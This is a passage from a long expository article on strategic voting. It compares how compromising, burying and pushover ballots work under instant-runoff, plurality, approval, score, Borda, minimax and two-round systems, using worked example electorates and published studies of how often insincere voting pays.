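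A's supporters face neither danger if they compromise in the first electorate, because C, their last choice, is already winning. The result can't get worse for them however many switch. Slinko and White call such a move an *escape*. They also count voting for Gore in 2000 as safe for Nader's supporters. In Florida, 97,488 people voted for Nader and Bush won by 537 votes, so too few of Nader's supporters switched.

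In a three-candidate election under instant-runoff voting (IRV), if sincere ballots would elect a voter's last choice, an insincere ranking cannot make the result worse for her. If they would elect her second choice, the only insincere ranking that can help her is a pushover vote, which can elect her last choice if too many people cast it.

Slinko and White proved that a voter can sometimes manipulate safely under every non-dictatorial method that lets each of at least three candidates win. This strengthens the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem by showing that fear of bad coordination cannot always keep everyone honest.

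Their voters, though, know everyone's true preferences and are unsure only about who will join in. A voter who relies on polls can't be sure she is in a position to escape. If the poll has A at 48–52 against C, there is a one-in-ten chance that A would have won the final. In that case a successful compromise replaces her first choice with her second, which is the risk the threshold for *u* measures.

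### Voters who won't put odds on the result

All the calculations so far need probabilities, and Meir, Lev and Rosenschein object in *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014) that people are notoriously bad at estimating them. Several researchers have therefore asked what a voter can conclude from knowing only which results are possible.

In *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011) describe a voter's knowledge as an *information set*, which contains every combination of ballots the others might have cast, given what she knows. A false ranking is a *dominating manipulation* if it never gives her a worse result than her true ranking and gives her a better one for at least one combination in the set. A cautious voter might insist on a dominating manipulation before giving up her sincere ballot.

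A voter with no information never has reason to rank insincerely under the Borda count, or under other methods that award points by position if there are enough voters. Conitzer and colleagues stated the same for every method that always elects the Condorcet winner. Reijngoud and Endriss found a counterexample with four voters in *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information* (2012), and proved the result for methods that also handle tied one-to-one contests properly, such as minimax.

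Neither paper's theorems on voters with no information cover IRV, but we can work out the three-candidate case from the list of pivotal events. For each insincere ranking worth considering, there is a pivotal event in which the sincere ballot does better. If a voter thinks all of these events are possible, no insincere ranking dominates her sincere one.

Reijngoud and Endriss compared polls that publish different things, from every ballot down to the winner's name alone. Under plurality and the Borda count, the winner's name is enough to give a voter a reason to rank insincerely. Suppose a voter prefers C to A and A to B, and a poll that includes her own sincere answer shows B winning. If the others vote as they told the pollster, B wins if she ranks sincerely. Moving A to the top of her ballot would either leave B the winner or elect A, so it can't hurt her.

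Conitzer and colleagues had said that a cautious voter under plurality has no reason to abandon her favorite if she knows only who is winning. Their disagreement with Reijngoud and Endriss comes from what "winning" includes. In Conitzer and colleagues' version, the voter knows who leads before she votes, so her vote might still elect her favorite, whereas in Reijngoud and Endriss's version she already knows from the poll that it won't.

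The same reasoning applies to any method, including IRV. A voter who learns that her sincere ballot will elect her last choice cannot get a worse result by changing it, but she needs more information to choose a change that is likely to work.

Conitzer and colleagues also studied a voter who knows most of the other rankings, but not how some voters order certain pairs of candidates. Under the Borda count, deciding whether this voter has a dominating manipulation is NP-hard even if each ballot is missing at most four pairs, so no known procedure solves every case quickly as the number of candidates grows. The same is true of several other methods, but not of plurality. The researchers concluded that limiting what voters know is a promising way to prevent strategic voting.

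Limiting poll information is a less promising way to prevent insincere rankings than it sounds. Election officials can't stop newspapers from publishing polls, and few voters insist on a ranking that can never hurt them. With the 30, 30, 40 poll and *u* = 0.4, ranking B first clearly has the higher expected benefit, but it isn't a dominating manipulation, because A might beat C.

Meir and colleagues relax the standard by having the voter consider only results close to the latest poll. She drops a candidate if voting for another would be at least as good for her in all of those results and better in some. Suppose a plurality poll has *a* on 45 votes, *b* on 40 and *c* on 15. A voter who prefers *c* to *b* and *b* to *a*, and who thinks each total might be off by up to ten, should vote for *b*, because *c* can't win in any result she thinks possible. She doesn't need probabilities, because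 she just picks her favorite among the candidates near enough to the leader. If *n* voters with the same degree of uncertainty start from sincere ballots over *m* candidates and revise them one at a time, they stop after at most *n*(*m* − 1) changes.

Their theory covers only plurality, but the test is easy to apply to an A-B-C voter in the first electorate. If she thinks fewer than 5% of voters might rank the candidates differently from the poll, her ballot cannot affect the result. If she thinks between 5% and 7.5% might, B-A-C is never worse than her true order and sometimes better. Above 7.5%, some possible results have A tied with B for last place and able to beat C, so neither ballot dominates. The test supports compromising only between 5% and 7.5%, whereas the threshold for *u* gives an answer for any amount of doubt about the poll.

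*An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (Surugue and Destercke, 2026) covers voters who have some idea of the odds but can't give exact figures. It lets a voter hold a range of probabilities. One of the paper's decision rules is pessimistic, so she switches only if the expected gain is at least zero under the least favorable probabilities in her range and positive under the most favorable.

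They also consider only plurality, but their rule can be applied to the IRV threshold. If a voter puts A's chance of beating C between 5% and 30%, and B's between 60% and 80%, the case least favorable to compromising is 30% for A and 60% for B. A pessimist should then compromise if *u* is at least 0.5. In the most favorable case, 5% and 80%, 0.07 would be enough. Another of their rules weights the two cases by how optimistic the voter is.

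### What computers learned from partial information

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured how much different kinds of information help a voter choose a ranking. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to choose a ranking for one voter. The input to each network was the value the voter placed on each candidate and one kind of information about the election. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, and covered eight voting methods, including plurality, IRV, Borda and minimax.

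There were six kinds of information:

- each candidate's number of first choices;
- the order of the candidates by first choices;
- which candidate wins each one-to-one contest;
- the size of each of those wins;
- the wins ranked from narrowest to widest;
- the winner if everyone votes sincerely.

The researchers scored each network by its average gain over voting sincerely, as a share of the gap between the voter's best and worst candidates. For comparison, they calculated what an ideal strategist who knew every ballot would gain.

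IRV was hard for the networks to exploit, although the ideal strategist gained more under it than under some of the other methods. Much of the opportunity for strategy under IRV depends on details missing from these summaries, such as where a candidate's ballots go after an elimination. According to JOP Blog, Eggers and Nowacki similarly found in a study of election surveys that opportunities for strategy under IRV tended to disappear as voters' beliefs became less precise.

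First-choice totals, which newspapers print most often, were a poor guide for strategic voters. They helped somewhat under several methods when there were three candidates. With six candidates, they were enough for a voter to benefit from voting strategically only under plurality, though Borda may be a borderline case.

Knowing who wins each one-to-one contest was much more useful. With two of the three ways of generating voters' preferences, this information let large enough networks gain from insincere rankings under all eight voting methods. Also knowing the margins of victory helped little, except under Borda and a related method.

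This result is compatible with Reijngoud and Endriss's proof that under plurality, with more than a handful of voters, knowing who would win each one-to-one contest never gives a voter a reason to vote insincerely. They counted a false ballot as justified only if it could never hurt the voter, whereas the networks only had to gain on average and could accept some losses. Most real voters are probably more like the networks.

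Under IRV, a network that knew only the sincere winner still got 30% to 40% of the ideal strategist's gain. Under minimax, the same information gave almost no gain or led to losses. Part of the gain under IRV probably comes from elections where the voter dislikes the sincere winner. She can then try another ranking at little risk, and under IRV, putting a more popular candidate first has a fair chance of electing someone she prefers.

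These results are a lower limit on how much the information can help a voter. The networks were a simple type, and each trained on about 300,000 practice elections on average, so a stronger program might find strategies that they missed. The best networks also got a smaller share of the ideal gain as the number of candidates rose from three to six.

Each network acted for a single voter. Holliday and colleagues leave manipulation by groups, which matters more in public elections, to future work.

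## How the best ballot differs from one voting method to another

Under instant-runoff voting (IRV), a ballot counts for one candidate at a time, so a voter has to guess who will survive each round. Plurality, approval voting, score voting and the Borda count elect the candidate with the highest total, so a voter needs to know only which two candidates might be nearly tied for first place. With three candidates, these methods have three pivotal events, compared with 12 under IRV.

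### Rating candidates by their close races

Myerson and Weber (1993) used this fact in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* to compare plurality, approval voting and the Borda count. Weber explains the calculation in *Approval Voting*.

Let *p*(A,B) be the probability that, if any two candidates are nearly tied for first, those two are A and B. Suppose also that a ballot's chance of turning a win for B into a win for A is proportional to the number of points by which it favors A. Each candidate then has a rating (Weber's term is "prospective ranking"):

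R(A) = *p*(A,B) × (*u*(A) − *u*(B)) + *p*(A,C) × (*u*(A) − *u*(C)),

where *u* is the value the voter puts on a candidate's winning. R(B) and R(C) have the same form. The expected benefit of a ballot is proportional to the sum, over all the candidates, of the points it gives each one times that candidate's rating.

A plurality voter should vote for the candidate with the highest rating, and a Borda voter should rank the candidates in order of rating. An approval voter should approve every candidate whose rating is above zero.

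In Weber's example, a voter values candidates A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0. She thinks a near-tie has a 70% chance of being between A and B, 20% between A and C, and 10% between B and C. A's rating is 0.7 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.5, B's is −0.7 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = −3.0, and C's is −0.2 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = −2.5. The first row of the table shows her best ballots. The other rows use the same values but different beliefs about near-ties.

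| *p*(A,B), *p*(A,C), *p*(B,C) | Ratings of A, B, C | Plurality | Borda | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 5.5, −3.0, −2.5 | A | A-C-B | A |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 8.0, −0.5, −7.5 | A | A-B-C | A |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 2.5, 3.0, −5.5 | B | B-A-C | A and B |

An approval voter always has reason to approve her favorite, whose rating can never be negative, and never has reason to approve her last choice, whose rating can never be positive. Under plurality and Borda, a positive rating is not enough to put a candidate first, because the candidates compete for places on the ballot. In the last row, B takes the top place from A.

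### Plurality: vote in the main race

With a win for A again worth 1, a win for B *u* and a win for C 0, a plurality voter should vote for B instead of A when

*u* × *p*(B,C) > *p*(A,C) + 2(1 − *u*) × *p*(A,B).

The factor of 2 appears because moving a vote from A to B changes the gap between them by two. If A has no chance of a near-tie with anyone, the right-hand side is zero, and everyone who prefers B to C should vote for B. Under IRV, an A-voter must also consider whether B would do better than A in a final against C.

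In the first example electorate, sincere votes give A 35, B 25 and C 40. Either of two groups can stop C from winning. If 16 of A's supporters vote for B, B wins with 41 votes. If six of the ten B-A-C voters vote for A, A wins with 41. But if the 16 A supporters and all ten B-A-C voters switch, A has 29 votes, B has 31, and C still wins with 40.

Polls influence which strategy voters follow. A poll of this electorate's first choices puts A and C in front, so the B-A-C voters should switch to A and the B-C-A voters to C. C then beats A 55 to 45, and B, who would beat either of them head-to-head, gets no votes. If an early poll had put B ahead of A, A's supporters would have been the ones with reason to switch, and B would have beaten C 60 to 40.

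Myerson and Weber call an outcome a *voting equilibrium* when the voters' beliefs about which races are close lead them to cast ballots that make those beliefs correct. In their example, 30% of voters value candidates A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, another 30% value them at 9, 10 and 0, and the other 40% care only about C. Plurality voting has three equilibria in this case. The first two groups all vote for A, they all vote for B, or each group votes for its own favorite and C wins. The split can last because voters think A and B are equally likely to be nearly tied with C, so neither group has a reason to switch.

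In the second example electorate, A has 41 votes, B 39 and C 20. If three of the eight C-B-A voters switch to B, B wins 42 to 41. The 12 C-A-B voters can reverse this by switching to A. If all of C's supporters switch to their second choices, A wins 53 to 47.

Green-Armytage's *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (2013) gives the best plan for a group under eight voting methods. The simplest is the plurality plan, in which everyone who prefers the challenger to the sincere winner votes for the challenger. If that fails, no other plan can elect the challenger.

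### Approval voting: compare everyone with the leader

With three candidates, the best approval ballot is always sincere, meaning that the voter never approves one candidate while leaving out another she likes better. With four, it may not be. Weber gives the example of a voter who thinks a near-tie is equally likely between her first and second choices or between her third and fourth, and impossible between any others. She should approve only her first and third choices. Weber thinks such beliefs are odd, and shows that the best ballot is sincere if any two candidates' relative chances of being in a near-tie with a third are the same whoever the third is.

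Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, replaced the ratings with two comparisons, and in *The Leader Rule* (2009) he gave the result its name. The voter needs only to guess who will come first and who will come second:

- Approve every candidate you prefer to the expected leader.
- Approve the leader too if you prefer him to the expected runner-up.
- Approve nobody else.

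In a large electorate, some near-ties are far less likely than others. If a lower-placed candidate comes close to winning, he is far more likely to be nearly tied with the leader than with anyone else, so the voter should compare him with the leader. The leader is most likely to be nearly tied with the runner-up, so the voter should compare those two. Strength of preference doesn't affect the best ballot, because the most likely near-tie involving each candidate outweighs all the others combined.

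Suppose the voters in the first example electorate begin by approving only their favorites, and then apply the leader rule after each poll.

| Poll | A | B | C | Expected leader and runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorites only | 35 | 25 | 40 | C, then A |
| After one revision | 45 | 60 | 55 | B, then C |
| After two revisions | 35 | 60 | 40 | B, then C |

After the second revision, nobody has a reason to change again. In the second electorate, one revision changes the totals for A, B and C from 41, 39 and 20 to 53, 47 and 20, and they stay there.

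Laslier proved that this pattern is general. In an equilibrium without ties, the leader's total is the number of voters who prefer the leader to the runner-up, and each other candidate's total is the number who prefer that candidate to the leader. The winner must therefore be the Condorcet winner. If no Condorcet winner exists, the polls cannot settle. In the opening section's cycle, with 35 A-B-C voters, 33 B-C-A and 32 C-A-B, if everyone follows the leader rule, the lead passes from A to C to B and back to A.

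The theorem rests on Laslier's strong assumption that each vote has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded, nicknamed the "Florida tremble" after the 2000 presidential count. Independent errors largely cancel in a big electorate, so the voters know the final totals almost exactly. Polling errors don't cancel, since a poll that misses one voter of a certain kind tends to miss many. If the order of the candidates is in real doubt, a voter does better to use the ratings, which take strength of preference into account. In the second row of the ratings table, the voter who values B at 5 should leave him off. If she valued him at 8, his rating would be 0.4 and she should approve him.

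Approval voting can also elect the minority's candidate when two similar candidates share a majority. In the electorate of 30, 30 and 40, if C looks likely to win, all 60 majority voters approve both A and B, who rise to 60 each. C now looks beaten and the race seems to be between A and B, so each half of the majority stops approving the other half's candidate. The totals return to 30, 30 and 40, and C wins.

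Weber reports three approval equilibria for this electorate. In two of them, the majority settles on one candidate, A or B, who beats C by 60 approvals to 40. In the third, a third of the majority's voters approve both A and B, all three candidates have about 40 approvals, and a near-tie between A and B is nine times as likely as either of the other two possible near-ties. Unlike plurality, approval voting has no equilibrium in which C is the only likely winner. But C still has a good chance of winning in the third equilibrium, even though 60% of voters rank C last.

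### Score voting: use the ends of the scale

For each candidate, a score voter also gains the points she gives times the candidate's rating, and she can score each candidate separately. Every extra point for a candidate with a positive rating helps her, so she should give those candidates the maximum and give zero to candidates with negative ratings. On a scale from 0 to 10, the voter in the last row of the ratings table should give 10 to A, 10 to B and 0 to C. If she gives B an honest 5, she helps him against C only half as much as she could have.

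Score voting is strategically equivalent to approval voting in large elections. *Preference intensity representation* proves more generally that any two rules that add up points are also equivalent in large elections if they have the same extremal ballots, meaning ballots that are not mixtures of other ballots.

A middle score can be a voter's best choice when there are few voters and she knows the totals almost exactly. Suppose she prefers B to C and C to A, and thinks one of two situations holds before she votes. In one, A has 504 points, C has 500 and B is far behind. In the other, C has 503, B has 500 and A is far behind. If she gives B 10 points, C 5 and A 0, she elects C in the first situation and B in the second, which is the best she can do in each. If she gave C 0, A would win the first, and if she gave C 10, C would win the second. *Overstating* confirms that voters in small electorates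 need not exaggerate, but adds that offering them more grades makes little difference to which candidates can win.

If everyone starts by supporting only her favorite, the smallest changes that work in the example electorates involve the same numbers of voters under approval and score voting as under plurality. But those voters give up less under approval and score voting. For example, the 16 A-voters who elect B in the first electorate can give both A and B full support, instead of abandoning A as they must under plurality.

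### The Borda count: bury the main rival

If a Borda voter expects the main race to be between her favorite and her second choice, the one point she gives her second choice counts against her favorite. In terms of *u*, an A-B-C voter should submit A-C-B when

(1 − *u*) × *p*(A,B) > *p*(A,C) + 2*u* × *p*(B,C).

The right-hand side is what the voter loses by helping C. If C can't win, that loss is close to zero, so burying B does her little harm, however much she likes B.

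In the second example electorate, sincere ballots give A 133 points, B 127 and C 40. Each B-A-C voter who submits B-C-A instead takes a point from A and gives it to C, so if seven of them do this, A drops to 126 and B wins. Even if all 39 did it, B would still win with 127 points to A's 94 and C's 79.

But A's 41 supporters can do the same to B. Two A-C-B ballots put A back in front, 126 to 125, and B's supporters then need two more burying ballots to retake the lead, and so on. Each burying ballot gives a point to C, the last choice of 80 of the 100 voters. Once 32 voters on each side are burying, C has 104 points, A 101 and B 95. If all of A's and B's supporters do it, C wins with 120.

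Each majority voter is right to bury if the others keep C out of contention, so no single voter can prevent this by being sensible. Myerson and Weber's electorate of 30, 30 and 40 shows how such a contest might settle. Sincere Borda ballots would give C 80 points for every 100 voters, and A and B about 110 each. In equilibrium, 20 of the 60 majority voters give their middle point to C, so all three candidates have about 100. C then has a serious chance of winning, even though C would lose to either rival by 60 to 40. For majority voters to be indifferent between burying and not, a near-tie between A and B must be 28 times as likely as a near-tie between C and either A or B.

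In the first example electorate, burying has no upside at all. Ballots from 100 voters hand out 300 points, so the winner must have at least 100. Even if every supporter ranks C first, C has only 95 points, and A has only 80. Neither group can elect its favorite over B by moving other candidates around. They can do themselves harm, however:

| Voters who bury B | Result under Borda | Result under minimax |
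|---|---|---|
| C-voters submit C-A-B | 23 or more elect A, their last choice | 21 or more elect A |
| A-voters submit A-C-B | 16 or more elect C, their last choice | 11 or more elect C |

Under the Borda count, a group of voters that shifts every rival's points to one outsider may elect the outsider. With more than three candidates, the group has more room to avoid this. In Green-Armytage's plan, the group's members rank their own candidate first, then the candidates who have no chance of catching up, and spread the last places among the remaining threats.

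### Condorcet methods: burying takes many more voters

Green-Armytage proved that no group can gain by compromising under a Condorcet method if there is a Condorcet winner. Voters who would rather elect B already rank B above the winner, so moving B to the top of their ballots changes none of the winner's one-to-one contests. In that case, voters don't have to abandon their favorite, as plurality voters often do.

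When there is no Condorcet winner, compromising can help a voter. Suppose 35 voters rank the candidates A-B-C, 33 rank them B-C-A and 32 rank them C-A-B. Minimax elects A, whose worst defeat, 65–35 against C, is the smallest of the three. The B-C-A voters like A least. If four of them submit C-B-A instead, B's win over C shrinks from 68–32 to 64–36, and C wins because its worst defeat is now the smallest.

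Burying works differently under minimax than under Borda. Suppose B's supporters want to beat A, the Condorcet winner. They can't undo B's loss to A, because they already rank B above A. B can win only if they rank another candidate, C, above A, so that A loses to C by more than B loses to A.

In the second electorate, A beats B 53 to 47 and C 80 to 20. For B to win under minimax, 34 of the 39 B-A-C voters must submit B-C-A, compared with seven under Borda. The first 30 switches don't change the winner. The 31st gives C a win over A, but A still has the smallest defeat. With 34 switches, C beats A 54 to 46, which is worse than B's 53 to 47 loss to A, so B wins.

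With three candidates, burying the Condorcet winner can't work under minimax if the voters who rank him first outnumber those who prefer the challenger to him, because his first-place voters won't help bury him. In the second electorate, 41 voters rank A first and 47 prefer B to A, so A is vulnerable to burying. If seven of the 12 C-A-B voters had ranked A first instead, he would have had 48 first-place votes against those 47 and been safe.

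The large number of voters needed gives some protection, because a campaign would have to persuade almost every supporter to rank a despised candidate second. The plan can also backfire if the other side does the same. If 34 B-voters and 31 A-voters bury each other's candidate, C beats A 54 to 46 and B 51 to 49. C is then the Condorcet winner on the ballots, so every Condorcet method elects C.

Minimax is a fair stand-in for several similar methods. Durand's *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) studies a model in which one ranking is more popular than the rest. In this model, minimax and three other Condorcet methods (ranked pairs, Schulze and Young) stop being vulnerable to manipulation by groups of voters at exactly the same level of popularity. Other Condorcet methods have different thresholds.

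### The two-round runoff: pushover voting with a second chance

The second round has only two candidates, so a voter should always vote for the one she prefers. Strategy matters only in the first round, where she has one vote.

Under the two-round system, six A-voters in the first example electorate can elect B by voting for him, as they can under IRV. The first round is then A 29, B 31, C 40. C's supporters can again reply with pushover votes for A. Under IRV those ballots stay with A in the final, but two-round voters can switch back to C for the second round.

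| C-voters who support A first | IRV winner | Two-round winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | B | B |
| 2 | B or C, by lot | B or C, by lot |
| 3 or 4 | C | C |
| 5 | C or A, by lot | C |
| 6 to 8 | A | C |
| 9 | A or B, by lot | B or C, by lot |
| 10 to 20 | B | B |
| 22 or more | A | A |

The pushover strategy succeeds with three to eight votes under the two-round system, but only with three or four under IRV. Casting too many pushover votes also does less harm than under IRV. If ten C-voters support A, C drops to third place and B wins the final, but B would have won anyway. At least 22 C-voters would have to support A, their last choice, to elect A with a first-round majority.

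Pushover votes can elect C only when A and B are close in the first round, so A's supporters can protect themselves by giving B a larger lead over A. If nine of them vote for B instead of six, the first round is A 26, B 34 and C 40. C's supporters then can't lift A past B without dropping C below B, so no number of pushover votes elects C.

The plan also becomes far harder when the sincere winner would beat the group's candidate in the final. Durand (2025) points out in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* that the group must then keep the sincere winner out of the final by dividing its first-round votes so that both its own candidate and a third one finish ahead of him. In the second electorate, B and C would each need at least 42 votes to pass A's 41, or 84 in total. B's 47 potential supporters and the 12 C-A-B voters have only 59 between them.

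#### What happens when everyone is strategic

*Majority runoff elections* (Bouton and Gratton, 2015) models a large electorate in which all voters respond to one another. The model has three candidates, allows every order and strength of preference, and gives the weaker finalist some chance of winning the second round. Bouton and Gratton kept only equilibria that would survive a small error in the polls.

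Two types of equilibrium remain. In one, only two candidates receive votes, as under plurality, and one of them wins outright in the first round. Such an equilibrium exists for every pair of candidates. In the other, which exists only for some electorates, all three candidates receive votes. Everyone who prefers the front-runner to the runner-up votes for the front-runner, and some supporters of the opponent less likely to beat the front-runner vote for the stronger opponent.

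Some voters vote insincerely in both types. In each, a single vote is most likely to matter by deciding whether the front-runner wins a majority in the first round. A voter whose favorite is running third, and who prefers the front-runner to the runner-up, should therefore vote for the front-runner to end the election there and avoid the risk of an upset. Contrary to a common claim, having two rounds does not free strategic voters to vote for their favorite in the first.

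Pushover voting isn't stable either. If a vote were most likely to matter by deciding who comes second, every strategic voter would vote for one of the two candidates competing for that place. The front-runner would then have no votes, so he could not be the front-runner. If a vote were most likely to matter by giving the front-runner a majority, his supporters should vote for him. A pushover equilibrium therefore needs the two events to be exactly equally likely. Bouton and Gratton give an example in which the front-runner has 47.549% of the vote, the stronger opponent 24.451% and the weaker one 28%. If the stronger opponent lost any support, a large share of the pushover voters would go back to the front-runner.

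This fits the first example electorate, where the three-to-eight window depends on A's supporters stopping at six switchers. The result concerns stable behavior, however, and a well-organized group that surprises everyone else can still succeed.

Bouton and Gratton also considered electorates that mix strategic voters with sincere ones, who always vote for their favorite. Suppose 41% of voters rank the front-runner first, 30% the strong opponent and 29% the weak one, and the strong opponent would beat the front-runner 53 to 47 in the second round. If 11% of voters are strategic, the front-runner's strategic supporters who find the weak opponent acceptable can vote for him and put him ahead of the strong one, 32.1% to 31.4%. The front-runner then wins the second round with 55.5%. Such an equilibrium requires the front-runner's sincere supporters to make up more than a third of all voters.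 If at least 63% of voters are strategic, as one study of real elections estimated, more than 91% of the electorate would have to rank him first, compared with 37% if only 10% of voters are strategic.

Real electorates include many sincere voters. In the basic model, if every voter were strategic, the first-round leader would never gain votes between the rounds and would usually lose the second. In American runoffs, the first-round leader wins about 70% of the time. Bouton and Gratton cite a French survey that looked for pushover voters, people planning to desert their party in the first round to help it in the second, and found none.

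Strategic voting can also keep the strongest head-to-head candidate out of the final round. In one of their examples, 35% of voters rank S first, 40% W and 25% R, and S would beat either rival head-to-head. In equilibrium, R gets 45%, W 36% and S 19%, because voters who prefer S expect a contest between the other two. They compare this with the 2007 French presidential election, in which most polls showed the centrist François Bayrou beating any opponent in the second round, but he didn't reach it.

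### The two example electorates under each method

The table shows the smallest group of like-minded voters that can get a better result when everyone else votes sincerely. For the first electorate, it also shows the A-voters' plan to elect B where that takes more people. The approval and score voting entries are based on all voters initially supporting only their favorites. Under IRV, no like-minded group can get a better result in the second electorate, where A beats each rival head-to-head and has more than a third of the first-place votes.

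| Method | Typical optimal ballot | How it backfires | First electorate | Second electorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The better of the two front-runners | Groups settle on different candidates | 6 B-A-C voters elect A; 16 A-voters elect B | 3 C-B-A voters elect B |
| Two-round runoff | Someone who can win the final | The favorite might have won it | 6 A-voters elect B | No group can gain |
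| IRV | Sincere, or a compromise on someone who can win the final | The favorite might have won it | 6 A-voters elect B | No group can gain |
| Approval and score | Full support for everyone better than the leader, and for the leader if he is better than the runner-up | Two allied camps drop each other's candidate | 6 B-A-C voters elect A; 16 A-voters elect B | 3 C-B-A voters elect B |
| Borda | Favorite first, main rival last | Both camps bury, and an outsider wins | No group can gain | 7 B-voters elect B |
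| Minimax | Usually sincere; burying needs a large group | Both camps bury, and an outsider wins | No group can gain | 34 B-voters elect B |

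## How often insincere voting pays under each method

A group can gain from insincere ballots under instant-runoff voting (IRV) but not the Borda count in the first example electorate, and under Borda but not IRV in the second. To find out which method rewards insincere voting more, researchers have to test many elections and decide what to measure.

Most studies count the elections in which some group could have elected a candidate it liked better by voting insincerely. Others calculate how much a voter can expect to gain by submitting her optimal ballot instead of her sincere one, or how likely a ballot is to be pivotal. These measures can give conflicting results even in a very simple race.

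Suppose A is certain to finish last, and one extra vote for B has a 1-in-10,000 chance of electing B instead of C. An extra vote for C has the same chance of electing C instead of B. A voter prefers A to B and B to C, and values a win by A at 1, by B at 0.6 and by C at 0.

| | Plurality | IRV |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that her sincere ballot is pivotal | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that a ballot for B is pivotal | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
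| Expected gain from voting for B | 0.00006 | 0 |

For a voter who prefers A and then B, the best ballot is equally likely to decide the election under plurality and instant-runoff voting (IRV). Only plurality gives her a reason to abandon A, because under IRV her sincere ballot transfers to B once A is eliminated.

### Expected gains under plurality and IRV

Eggers and Nowacki, who summarize their results in a JOP Blog post, took voters' preferences from 160 election surveys covering about 220,000 people. For each voter, they calculated the expected gain from casting her optimal ballot instead of her sincere one, under both plurality and IRV. They repeated this for different assumptions about how precisely she could predict the result and how many other voters were strategic.

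When voters could predict the result fairly precisely and few others were strategic, the average gain from strategic voting was about five times as large under plurality as under IRV. The gap grew when voters were less certain or more of the other voters were strategic. It remained when Eggers and Nowacki let the voting method affect voters' preferences or the number of parties.

When voters have precise beliefs and everyone else votes sincerely, more voters on average could gain from voting insincerely under IRV than under plurality, and in some electorates far more. The average gain across all voters is the share who could gain multiplied by the average gain among them, so in roughly these conditions an IRV voter who could gain at all could expect less than a fifth of what a plurality voter in that position could.

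Insincere voting probably gains voters little under IRV, and much less than under plurality, because a sincere IRV ballot usually still counts in the contest between the leading candidates, as in the example above.

Strategic voting by others also has opposite effects under the two methods. Under plurality, each supporter who deserts a trailing candidate makes him less likely to tie for first place, which gives his remaining supporters more reason to leave. Under IRV, once some voters compromise, others tend not to need to. If nine of A's supporters in the first electorate rank B first, B leads A by 34 to 26, and a tenth supporter doing the same would add very little.

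The wider gap when voters are less certain fits Holliday and colleagues' neural-network experiment, in which IRV was hard to exploit from partial information.

### The chance of casting a pivotal ballot

Baltz used his formula to compare how often ballots are pivotal under IRV and plurality. He simulated elections with 1,000 voters and three, four or five candidates. In half of them the candidates had similar support, and in the other half 50% of the voters shared one ranking while the rest ranked the candidates at random. For each method, he added up the chances that each possible ballot would be pivotal. The totals were similar when the candidates had similar support. When one ranking was dominant, pivotal ballots were very rare under both methods, though the IRV total was about ten times as large.

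Baltz suggests that the two methods may offer similar strategic opportunities, but his numbers don't support a conclusion that strong, because he compares each ballot with staying at home rather than with voting sincerely. In the race between B and C above, each of the six IRV rankings has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being pivotal, for a total of 6 in 10,000. Plurality offers three possible votes, but a vote for A is useless, so its total is 2 in 10,000. IRV has the higher total, yet it gives nobody a reason to vote insincerely in this race.

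Adding up the chances also makes the methods hard to compare, because a five-candidate election has 120 possible full rankings but only five possible plurality votes. The simulations are highly stylized, but they are reasonable evidence that an IRV ballot matters about as often as a plurality vote. They are compatible with Eggers and Nowacki's finding that voters have much less to gain from voting insincerely under IRV than under plurality.

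### Counting the elections that a group could change

In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (2015), Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman compared 54 voting rules. For each losing candidate in each simulated election, they checked whether the voters who preferred that candidate to the winner under sincere voting could get the candidate elected by changing their ballots in any way.

All of their elections had three candidates. Most came from the Politbarometer, a German survey in which people rate politicians. The researchers took every possible trio of politicians from 610 surveys between 1977 and 2008, which gave them 126,637 elections. They also recorded how often sincere voting elected the candidate with the highest total rating. Here are the results for the methods covered so far, and for one hybrid:

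| Method | A group could gain | Sincere voting elects the highest-rated candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Score voting | 81.9% | 100.0% |
| Borda | 37.7% | 95.4% |
| Approval | 28.1% | 95.4% |
| Plurality | 22.5% | 90.3% |
| Minimax | 15.4% | 95.2% |
| IRV | 2.0% | 94.5% |
| Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise IRV | 2.0% | 95.2% |
| Random ballot | 0.0% | 51.8% |

Score voting does so badly partly because people seldom use the whole scale when they answer honestly. Someone who rates three politicians 7, 5 and 4 can have much more effect by exaggerating the differences. When the researchers rescaled each person's honest ratings so that her favorite got the maximum and her last choice the minimum, the share of elections in which a group could gain by voting insincerely fell to 29.7%. The approval voting figure similarly depends on the researchers' assumption that a sincere voter approves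 every candidate she likes at least as much as her average for the three.

Green-Armytage and colleagues ran the same test on American election surveys, on a model in which voters and candidates have positions on eight issues, and on a model in which every division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. In all three, IRV and the hybrid were again the most resistant rules apart from the random ballot.

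Two other models gave more unusual results. One put everybody on a single left-right line, so only the two outermost candidates could be anyone's last choice. The other gave each voter a random ranking, which makes large elections far closer than real ones. The researchers considered both less realistic than the other four.

The hybrid in the table elects B in the first example electorate, where IRV elects C. Green-Armytage and colleagues proved that if a majority of voters can always elect anyone it wants under a method, adding a Condorcet step never lets a group gain from insincere voting in an election where it couldn't before.

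Suppose A wins under the original method when everyone votes sincerely, and no group can gain by voting insincerely. Then no majority prefers another candidate B to A, because that majority could have elected B. Only A can be the Condorcet winner, so the hybrid elects A too. Voters who prefer B to A already rank B above A, so they can't make B the Condorcet winner by changing their ballots. By assumption, they can't elect B under the original count either.

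By the same reasoning, a group of voters can always gain from insincere voting under IRV when a Condorcet winner loses. A majority prefers the Condorcet winner to the candidate who won, and could have changed the result by ranking the Condorcet winner first. A Condorcet winner lost in the first electorate and in Alaska in August 2022.

### More candidates: plurality, two rounds and IRV

Durand compared IRV, the two-round system and plurality for any number of candidates. Simulations of three-candidate races can't show how IRV and the two-round system differ when more candidates run.

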